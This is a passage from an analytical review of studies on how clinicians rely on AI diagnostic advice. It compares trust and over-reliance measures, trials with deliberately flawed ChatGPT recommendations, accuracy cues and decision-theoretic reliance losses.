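Neither trial had trust as a main outcome. Qazi and colleagues registered two outcomes, the reasoning score and the final diagnosis, and Jabbour and colleagues' main outcome was diagnostic accuracy. Wrong advice changed clinicians' conclusions in both trials, but the results don't show whether those clinicians trusted the AI.

A physician might score badly on a flawed vignette because they trusted ChatGPT and copied its answer. Another might distrust ChatGPT and check its reasoning carefully, but still find the false argument convincing. Lowering trust would help the first physician, but the second needs better evidence or more knowledge. Without trust ratings for each case, researchers also can't tell whether physicians doubted the flawed recommendations they followed.

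The consultation rates are the closest thing to evidence on trust in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Physicians given flawed advice might have consulted the chatbot less if they had noticed the errors and lost faith in it, but about 70% of each group consulted it. This measure is coarse because a physician can consult advice in order to argue with it. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) cannot be calculated because the physicians gave no answer before they could see the advice.

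### Is it automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the lower scores in the trial do not necessarily show automation bias, because wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The trial's registry record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, treats a larger gap between the two groups as stronger automation bias. If the researchers had planted the same three errors in a textbook or a colleague's notes, the physicians would probably have scored lower then too, and the same definition would count this as automation bias even though no AI was involved.

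There is good evidence that misleading information can sway physicians even when it doesn't appear to come from an AI. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, which compared ChatGPT with junior residents, cites studies in which biasing information also swayed more experienced physicians, with no AI involved. In the first X-ray experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when it was attributed to a radiologist as when it was attributed to an AI.

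The objection also applies to a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These differences are very large, but they too combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones, and they can't show whether the same suggestions from a senior colleague would have done less damage.

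The best reply to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu is that automation bias does not require physicians to trust machines more than other sources. If the term means checking a machine's advice too little, it applies even to a physician who would be just as careless with a colleague's advice. Qazi and colleagues' physicians had been taught to evaluate the chatbot's output, could consult other sources and did not have to use the chatbot. The researchers also designed errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. On this view, lower scores under those conditions mean that the physicians checked too little.

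But the trial did not record whether physicians checked the chatbot's answers, and even a careful physician could have been misled. The errors were meant to be ones that trained doctors could spot, but the trial had no group of physicians who were asked to look for them. The reply therefore supports the practical warning that a flawed chatbot leads to worse diagnoses than an accurate one, which Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection does not challenge, but it does not establish why the diagnoses were worse.

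Columbia DBMI reports that in the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement deferred to it more. Xu calls this a form of automation bias, but the finding is not decisive, because a colleague's opinion might well have the same effect if it came first.

A trial could test whether wrong advice misleads physicians more when they think it comes from AI than when they think it comes from a colleague. It would give physicians identical advice, right or wrong, randomly attribute it to a chatbot or a colleague, and include a group without advice. Suppose physicians score 75% alone and 57% with wrong advice attributed to a chatbot, while right advice helps equally under either attribution. If they also score 57% when the same wrong advice is attributed to a colleague, the wrong information accounts for the whole 18-point drop.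 If they score 70% with the colleague's version, 13 of the 18 points depend on the attributed source. Logging how long physicians spent on each recommendation and what they looked up would show whether they checked too little, which is a separate question from whether they checked machines less than people.

Parts of this design already exist. The X-ray experiments varied the label but had no group without advice. A Japanese trial that did not vary the label did include such a group. Its 22 physicians diagnosed 16 vignettes, half of them with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses and half without. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports that the list contained the right diagnosis for only eight of the vignettes, so help and harm can be estimated separately. The main report, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis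 List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, says the researchers measured trust in the AI only with a yes-or-no question, so trust can't be compared across cases.

The full design would need many more physicians than any of these trials had, except the X-ray experiments. Qazi and colleagues' interval runs about 6 points either side of their estimate. If their trial were repeated under two labels with 88 physicians, it would reliably detect a difference between the two gaps only if that difference were at least 11 or 12 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take around 470 physicians.

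### A traffic light for each recommendation

In a second trial, the same team tried to reduce the damage. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who each evaluated six vignettes with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations available. This time everybody's recommendations had deliberate errors in three vignettes. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

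- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give physicians a realistic expectation of the model.
- A numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, which came from averaging the output of three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher on the same kind of reasoning measure (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). The benefit is probably real but could be anything from trivial to very large.

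The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues because every physician in the treatment group saw both. Four groups would have separated them: no cue, benchmark accuracy only, traffic light only, and both. This design need not take more physicians. With 18 in each group, comparing the 36 who saw the traffic light with the 36 who didn't would estimate its effect, and dividing the same 72 by whether they saw the benchmark figure would estimate the effect of that figure. If neither cue changes the effect of the other, each estimate would be about as precise as the trial's current estimate for both cues together.

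The benchmark figure may have contributed little to the result. Half the recommendations in the trial were flawed, while a current model's benchmark accuracy is usually well above 50%, so a physician who took such a figure at face value would have trusted these recommendations too much.

The traffic light, on the other hand, gave physicians new information by showing them the verdict of three other models. A red light beside a planted error came close to labelling the answer as wrong. The trial's stated aim was to match physicians' scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation, but physicians could have gained 7.6 points by following the light without scrutinising anything more closely.

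Planted errors may also make such a light look better than it would be in use. ChatGPT-5.1 did not make these errors on its own, so other models were not especially likely to make them too. When a model does get a diagnosis wrong on its own, perhaps because the case is misleading, other models may well make the same mistake and give the wrong diagnosis a green light. Testing the light on ChatGPT's own errors would show how much it still helps.

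The 7.6-point gain could reflect less over-reliance or less under-reliance. If it came entirely from the three flawed vignettes, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those, and the cues reduced over-reliance. If it came entirely from the other three, a green light may have led physicians to adopt correct advice they would otherwise have ignored. That would reduce under-reliance but leave the planted errors as damaging as before. Separate scores for flawed and unflawed vignettes would distinguish the two, and Qazi and colleagues say they will release the data when the article is published.

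A hospital could go further and hide any recommendation that the other models flag as doubtful. Researchers who estimate the effect of this often assume that people then decide as they would without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) points out that the two situations differ, because someone who knows that a recommendation was hidden has learned something about the case. So even a trial with an unaided group would not show what physicians do when a recommendation is hidden.

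### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Some evidence on the separate effects of the two cues comes from a study outside medicine, despite its title. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang, Gurney and colleagues (2026) recommend ways to calibrate physicians' reliance on AI, based on a study of 272 participants. They report that stating a system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but stating its accuracy on similar past cases did, and was especially useful when the AI was wrong but confident.

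The participants were not physicians. The study is evidently the one that four of the five authors described a year earlier in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were American adults from a paid online panel, who guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as their age, education and working hours. The researchers chose the task partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it needs no expert knowledge. Participants made 40 paid decisions after ten for practice, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right in 32 of the 40.

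Behzad and colleagues worked out the AI's accuracy on similar cases by training a second, simpler model to predict where the AI would be right or wrong. The second model grouped people with similar details. For each person, participants saw how often the AI had been right about others in the same group, for example 82.5% of the time.

| What participants saw besides the person's details | Correct decisions |
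|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 78.0% |
| AI prediction | 79.0% |
| AI prediction and its overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| AI prediction and its confidence in that prediction | 82.5% |
| AI prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The confidence score did slightly better than accuracy on similar people, although the later paper's title proposes going beyond it. Participants who saw either kind of information made significantly better decisions than those without AI, but that comparison includes the effect of the AI's prediction itself. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who also saw its accuracy on similar people gained 2.5 points, or one decision in 40. The standard error of such a difference is about 1.7 points, so the gain could be due to chance, as could the 1.9-point difference between them and the participants who saw only the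 overall accuracy. The results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' conclusion but do not establish it.

The effects on what participants accepted are clearer. The next table gives the odds of accepting the AI's prediction, relative to participants who saw only the prediction. Behzad and colleagues chose the eight wrong predictions so that the confidence score and the accuracy on similar people were both suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four.

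| | AI right | AI wrong, case information low | AI wrong, case information high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Confidence | 2.1 times | 0.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 times | 0.6 times | 1.9 times |

Telling participants that the AI was 80% accurate raised their acceptance of right and wrong predictions by about the same amount, although the increases for wrong ones could be due to chance. That would explain why the accuracy figure hardly improved their decisions. Information about the individual case helped them choose when to accept a prediction, but only to the extent that it was accurate. When it overstated the AI's reliability, participants accepted more wrong predictions than with the prediction alone.

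This contradicts the claim that showing accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In those cases, showing it was worse than giving no information. It was less harmful than showing the confidence score (1.9 times against 2.8), but Behzad and colleagues found that the difference was not significant.

If physicians respond as these participants did, the traffic light probably produced most of the gain in the 2026 trial, and a green light beside a wrong diagnosis would make physicians more likely to accept the diagnosis. However, physicians can check a recommendation against their own knowledge, while these participants had little to check the AI's guesses against.

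Behzad and colleagues also asked participants who had AI help to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that they had trusted the AI to provide useful suggestions. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although the groups had accepted the AI's predictions at different rates.

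## What the studies share and where their figures cannot be compared

The studies all compare clinicians' responses with reference answers, but they count different responses as trust in a wrong answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) counted a wrong answer as trusted if a physician ranked it first of three. Choudhury and colleagues counted it as trusted if a participant chose "accept". Küper and colleagues used a measure that covers only clinicians who began with the right answer, and Chanda and colleagues used the same one.

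| Study | Participants | Trust measure | Behaviour measure | Reference answer | AI wrong | Wrong advice trusted or followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 3 physicians | Ranking of three answers | None | Exam key, applied by an AI judge | 65% (with tools) | 24% ranked first |
| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | 138 radiologists, 127 other doctors | Four ratings per case | Accepting or rejecting a diagnosis | Experts who prepared the cases | 25% | 50% and 62% accepted |
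| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | Three ratings per case | Accepting or rejecting a recommendation | AI draft from a textbook, checked by a physician | 52% | 50% accepted |
| Vinas and colleagues | 105 and 118 people recruited as physicians | One rating of the AI, in one experiment | Which patients they treated | Recovery rates set by the researchers | Labels carried no information | No comparable figure |
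| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | One rating of the system | Judgement before and after advice | Diagnosis recorded for each image | 21% | 14% of right answers given up |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Whether citations supported the answer | Answer before and after advice | Exam key | 12.5% | 35% of right answers given up |
| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students | Accuracy implied by revisions | Probabilities before and after advice | Exam key | 27% | No comparable figure |
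| Qazi and colleagues (2025) | 44 physicians | None | Reasoning score | Scoring guide | Half the vignettes in one group | No comparable figure |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | None | Diagnosis | Physicians who reviewed the cases | Half the predictions came from a biased model | No comparable figure |

Only Gaube and colleagues and Choudhury and colleagues collected both a trust rating and a decision for every case. Studies often lack this pairing. Of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* that measured trust, 17 observed behaviour and only six used a calibration measure, such as how often trust was appropriate. The reviewers conclude that such mixed measures can't show how far stated trust departs from reliance, or in which direction. Trust or willingness to use AI increased in 28 of the 57 studies, but the reviewers warn against reading higher trust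 as a success.

They recommend that researchers combine trust ratings, observed behaviour and measures that link reliance to correctness, and do so at different error rates and under time pressure. No study in the table does all of this. Qazi et al. and Jabbour et al. varied the quality of the AI's advice but did not ask for trust ratings.

### Why 14% is not better than 50%

The rates of following wrong advice in the table's last column cannot be used to rank the clinicians, because they are shares of different things. The rates are 14% for Küper's dermatologists, 24% for Yan's physicians, 35% for Chanda's physicians and 50% for Choudhury's nurses and physicians.

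Küper and colleagues' 14% is 82 of 569 decisions in which the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The AI was also wrong in another 546 decisions, in which the dermatologist's first answer was wrong too, and in 543 of those the final answer stayed wrong. Choudhury's participants gave no first answer, so anyone who accepted an error they would have made anyway counts towards the 50%. Counting the other two studies in the same way changes the order:

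| | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Ended with a wrong answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 14% (82 of 569) | 56% (625 of 1,115) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 35% (17 of 48) | 66% (61 of 92) |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Unknown | 50% (374 of 748) |

On the second count, the dermatologists do slightly worse than the nurses. This ranking isn't fair either, because the lesions may have been harder than the vignettes. The 66% is also an upper limit on agreement with the AI, because a physician choosing among five options can give a wrong answer that differs from the AI's.

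Choudhury's 50% cannot be converted into a figure for the first column. The rate could be as low as 0%, if all 374 acceptances matched what participants already thought and so nobody gave up a right answer, or as high as 100%, if participants would have been right alone in exactly those 374 cases. Yan's 24% is even harder to convert, because physicians had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong.

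The 35% is easy to misread because two figures in Chanda's paper round to it. Physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35.4%). In the 23 of those decisions where a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept their own answer in eight (34.8%). Only the second figure appears in the abstract, and it measures resistance to the AI, not reliance on it.

Even the figures from two studies of skin lesions cannot be compared directly. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 survey of 50 general practitioners, found that only 10% correctly disagreed with an AI's wrong diagnosis, while Küper's dermatologists kept 86% of their right answers. The 10% is a share of doctors and counts those who would have made the same mistake alone as failures, whereas the 86% is a share of decisions and excludes such cases. Part of the gap is probably still real,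 since the practitioners who knew more dermatology rejected wrong advice more often.

The word "over-reliance" has the same problem. Raees and Papangelis find three definitions in the 22 experiments they review. Ten experiments use what they call the traditional view, which compares the final answer with the advice. Ten use relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), the "appropriateness view". Two use a "dominance view", which considers whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Applied to three of the patterns in Küper's data, the definitions give these labels:

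| First answer, AI advice, final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 543 | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 82 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | 139 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |

Depending on the definition, over-reliance covers 625, 82 or 221 cases, and the 221 include 139 in which the AI corrected a mistake. To compare two papers, a reader needs the counts behind their figures.

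RSR also leaves out right answers that clinicians abandon even though the AI gave the same answer. These made up only 6 of the 88 right answers that the dermatologists abandoned, but 33 of the 46 that clinicians abandoned in the ear-disease reader study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*.

### When the reference answer is wrong

All these counts assume that the researchers know which advice was wrong. Exam keys contain mistakes, and the more accurate the AI, the more those mistakes matter. If the AI gives the truly right answer to every question with a wrong key, then:

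share of apparent AI errors that are really key errors = share of keys that are wrong ÷ apparent AI error rate

As models improve, a growing share of the advice that exam-based studies count as wrong may be correct. If 2% of answer keys are wrong, up to 3% of the apparent errors made by Yan's tool-using model would be right answers, given its apparent error rate of 65%. The share rises to as much as 16% for Chanda's system, which had an apparent error rate of 12.5%, and 27% for GPT-5, which scored 92.7% on Chanda's larger set of dermatology questions.

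If 16% of Chanda's 48 decisions had a wrong answer key, about eight would drop out of the count. The 35% would fall to 23% if the physician had switched answers in all eight, and rise to 43% if the physician had kept the keyed answer in all eight. Chanda and colleagues took their questions from public collections of exam questions and had a language model check them for clear defects, such as duplicated or missing options. Because the model did not see the key, this check could not detect a wrong one.

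Expert judgement is an imperfect substitute because experts can disagree. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), evaluators ranked the diagnostic reasoning of physicians and language models on nine cases. Their agreement (Kendall's W) ranged from 0.39 to 0.67, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. People probably agree more about a diagnosis than about the quality of an argument. But Yan's three physicians also ranked answers and compared reasoning, so three others might have produced noticeably different results.

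The physician who reviewed Choudhury and colleagues' reference diagnoses corrected none of them. That is reassuring, but no second reviewer worked independently, so we don't know how often another physician would have agreed.

Yan's study adds an AI judge, which can misapply even a correct answer key. Yan and colleagues do not report how often physicians agreed with the judge. Suppose the judge marked ten right answers wrong, and physicians ranked those answers first 95% of the time, as they did other right answers. Nine or ten of the 49 cases counted as over-reliance would then be good choices, and the over-reliance rate would fall from 24% to 20%.

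A judge can also apply the key correctly and still disagree with a physician about which answers deserve trust. For *TrustMed-RL* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 200 AI work-ups that an automatic check had accepted. They scored how well the AI interpreted findings, used and revised its evidence, and grounded its conclusions. 67% of the work-ups scored at least 4 out of 5 on all three. These scores measure reasoning rather than correctness, so they do not give the check's error rate. But weak reasoning might lead a physician to rank a "right" answer low, and Yan's method would record that as aversion.

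### Errors that come after a good record

The AI's error rates in the first table range from 12.5% to 65%. Both the rate and the order of the errors can change how readily people accept advice.

In Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 mammography study, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. What should they have concluded from those ten? If they recognised all ten as correct and had started with no idea of the AI's accuracy, a standard estimate is:

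expected accuracy = (right answers seen + 1) ÷ (answers seen + 2)

That gives 11/12, or 92%. The AI was right on only 70% of the next 40 mammograms. Choudhury and colleagues produced a larger drop after a shorter run. After four right recommendations out of four, the same formula gives 83%, but only six of the remaining 17 were right (35%). In both studies, the early recommendations gave participants good reason to expect a more accurate system than they got.

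This may be partly why the accuracy of Dratsch's radiologists fell so steeply when the AI was wrong, but every radiologist saw the same opening run, so the study can't show how much it contributed. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students deferred more to a model they knew had been right, which suggests the effect could be large. Researchers could measure it by showing two groups the same mammograms with the same AI errors, placed early for one group and late for the other. For now, Dratsch's results apply to an AI that fails after a flawless start.

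Average trust is also hard to compare with the AI's accuracy when each participant sees only a few cases. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the AI was right on 12 of 21 X-ray examinations, but each participant saw only three of them, drawn at random. About 17% of participants would be expected to see the AI get all three right, and about 6% to see it get all three wrong. Trust fell on average over the session, but that average combines people who saw very different levels of accuracy.

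### Many decisions, few errors

A study with hundreds of decisions can contain very few pieces of wrong advice. In one of the smallest examples, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians and trainees four children's records each, two of which included an AI's suggested diagnosis.

| Study | Decisions with wrong advice | Clinicians | Different pieces of wrong advice |
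|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 1,115 | 223 | 5 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 748 | 68 | 22 |
| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | 530 | 265 | 8 |
| Yan and colleagues, with tools | 205 | 3 | 205 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 | 46 | More than 24 |
| Leroy and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Decisions by the same clinician tend to resemble each other, and so do decisions about the same case. An unusually convincing error will mislead many people at once. A common approximation for how much information remains is:

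effective number of decisions = decisions ÷ [1 + (decisions per group − 1) × correlation within groups]

Küper's 14% comes from 569 decisions about five lesions, or about 114 per lesion. If the decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If decisions about the same lesion had a modest correlation of 0.1 (an invented value), the 569 would carry only as much information as about 46 independent decisions, and the margin would grow to about 10 points. The 14% would then be compatible with a rate anywhere from 4% to 25% across similar lesions. Despite its size, the study may provide little more evidence of how clinicians respond to wrong advice than Chanda's 48 decisions do. Adding lesions with wrong advice would improve the estimate more than adding dermatologists, which would help little.

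Yan's study has the opposite shape, with plenty of errors but only three physicians.

Leroy and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time, compared with 67% for clinicians who had finished their training. The published percentages imply that trainees were right in none of four decisions and fully trained clinicians in four of six. The AI was wrong about only two children, and each clinician saw at most one of them with its advice. The 95% confidence interval for none of four extends to 60%, without allowing for how unusual those two children may have been. The paper reports p = 0.031 for the difference, using a test that treats all 42 AI-assisted decisions as independent.

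In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each read 20 brain scans with and without AI, and the researchers compared the total of 360 readings with the minimum their power calculation required. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Each group's 30 readings came from three readers with ten scans each, so one suggestible reader could account for up to ten of the drop of 12.

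Statistical models can account for this grouping. Choudhury and colleagues gave each participant and each of the 42 vignettes a separate baseline in their analysis of trust ratings, so their finding that trust was lower for wrong advice accounts for grouping by both participant and vignette. Their 50% acceptance rate is a raw percentage that isn't adjusted for either.

### Laypeople and physicians on the same task

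Much of the evidence on why people follow AI comes from laypeople. Raees and Papangelis review 22 experiments, which had about 309 participants on average, mostly crowd workers or other novices. Seven of the experiments used a simulated AI. Clinical experiments are rarely that large, so lay results may be used to fill gaps in the clinical evidence.

In Xu and colleagues' study in *Nature Medicine* (August 2026), laypeople and primary care physicians used AI on the same kind of task, diagnosing skin conditions from images. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that, in the study, a wrong AI diagnosis lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% when it came alone and by 21.1% when a language model explained it. Correct advice with an explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%.

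Columbia DBMI reports that physicians were not misled in this way, but explanations didn't clearly help them either. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's diagnosis alone and by 17.7% with the diagnosis and an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did improve the match between physicians' confidence in their own answers and their accuracy, a form of calibration that most of the studies in the first table did not measure.

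An experiment in which explanations persuade laypeople is poor evidence that explanations will persuade experienced physicians. Results from medical students may not apply to them either, since the students in Xu's study deferred to wrong advice more than the experienced doctors did.

One result held for both groups, which deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. Küper and Chanda asked for an unaided answer before showing the AI's advice, while Gaube and Choudhury showed the advice from the start, so the order alone could account for part of any difference between their results.

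Very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still made errors, so medical training doesn't always protect against over-reliance. The physicians in Xu's study may have resisted the AI's errors because of their experience, because of the task or because the errors were easy to spot. Comparing them with lay participants can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Relying too little and relying in the wrong places

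When a clinician with AI does worse than the AI alone, the clinician appears to have relied on it too little. But researchers who examine the individual errors often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this contradiction arises because the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes how often people follow the AI with whether they follow it on the right occasions.

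They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They then compare the person's actual score, B, with two benchmarks:

- R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the person's own answer and the AI's.
- Rᵐ is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

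The total loss, R − B, then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = R − Rᵐ

discrimination loss = Rᵐ − B

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the amount by which R exceeds the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The calculation needs an answer that the person gave before seeing the AI's. Among the studies that counted decisions, Küper's and Chanda's have one. The table below gives both losses in percentage points of accuracy, calculated from their published counts. The benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who always knows which of the two answers is right.

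| | Küper and colleagues | Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI followed when only one of the two was right | 11% | 58% |
| Share of those cases in which the AI was right | 71% | 78% |
| Ideal score (R) | 89.8% | 94.0% |
| Ideal score at the same reliance (Rᵐ) | 68.1% | 88.0% |
| Actual score (B) | 64.9% | 82.6% |
| Reliance loss | 21.7 points | 6.0 points |
| Discrimination loss | 3.1 points | 5.4 points |

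This is a better comparison than 14% against 35%. The dermatologists gave up fewer right answers mainly because they hardly ever followed the AI, which also accounts for seven-eighths of their loss. Chanda's physicians also followed the AI less often than they should have, but nearly half their loss came from following it on the wrong occasions.

A small discrimination loss doesn't prove good judgement, because people who rarely follow the AI have few chances to follow it wrongly. The dermatologists' 3.1 points come from only 221 switches, 82 of which were mistakes. No clinician can reach the ideal score, since nobody knows in advance which answer is right. Guo and colleagues treat a benchmark of this kind as an upper limit and also estimate a lower one by grouping similar cases.

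One reanalysis covered three experiments outside medicine. In one of them, people answered law-school entrance questions with AI help, and the original researchers had suspected that explanations led to over-reliance. Participants did rely on the AI more than an ideal decision-maker would have, but correcting this alone would have improved their results very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept. Information about when the AI tends to fail would therefore have been more useful than lowering trust across the board.

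In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much more accurate that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering people's answers. This kind of experiment can't show much about how well people judge when to rely on the AI, because the best strategy is close to accepting all of its answers. In the third, on the risk that defendants would be re-arrested, asking people for their own prediction first brought their reliance on the AI closer to the ideal but made them slightly worse at distinguishing when to follow it.

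### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

RSR and the simple acceptance count are both based on the result of a decision. Guo and colleagues build on Fok and Weld's distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the advice was the better choice given what was known beforehand.

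Küper's task shows how far the two can diverge. The dermatologists had heard that the AI was 80% accurate, and their own first answers were right 64% of the time. If the errors are independent and a dermatologist with average accuracy disagrees with the AI about whether a lesion is benign, the chance that the AI is right is:

(0.80 × 0.36) ÷ (0.80 × 0.36 + 0.20 × 0.64) = 69%

The actual figure was 71%, so following the AI was the better choice, though it would still have been wrong about three times in ten. Grading by outcome would count each of those errors as over-reliance. A dermatologist who was 90% sure about a particular lesion should have kept their own answer, because the same formula then gives the AI only a 31% chance of being right.

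In Chanda's study, a physician who adopted all of the system's answers would have had an RSR of zero but would have been right more often than the participating physicians were.

Rejecting correct advice can be reasonable too, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the chance of melanoma exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the average dermatologist thinks a lesion is malignant and the AI calls it benign, the chance of malignancy is still 31%, so the dermatologist should overrule the AI and do the biopsy, even though the AI is probably right. Every rate in the first table weights the two kinds of error equally.

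Having good reason to trust an AI doesn't excuse a clinician who ignores visible evidence that its advice is wrong, and patients can be harmed even when the decision to trust it was reasonable. In Choudhury's study, trusting the AI also became harder to defend with each case, because the feedback showed participants that it was often wrong.

Judging the strategy requires knowing what clinicians believed about the AI, and the researchers told them very different things. Gaube and colleagues described both sources of advice as performing as well as experts, and Khanna and colleagues put the AI's accuracy at "above 70%". Chanda and colleagues did not reveal in their invitations that some of the AI's answers would be wrong.
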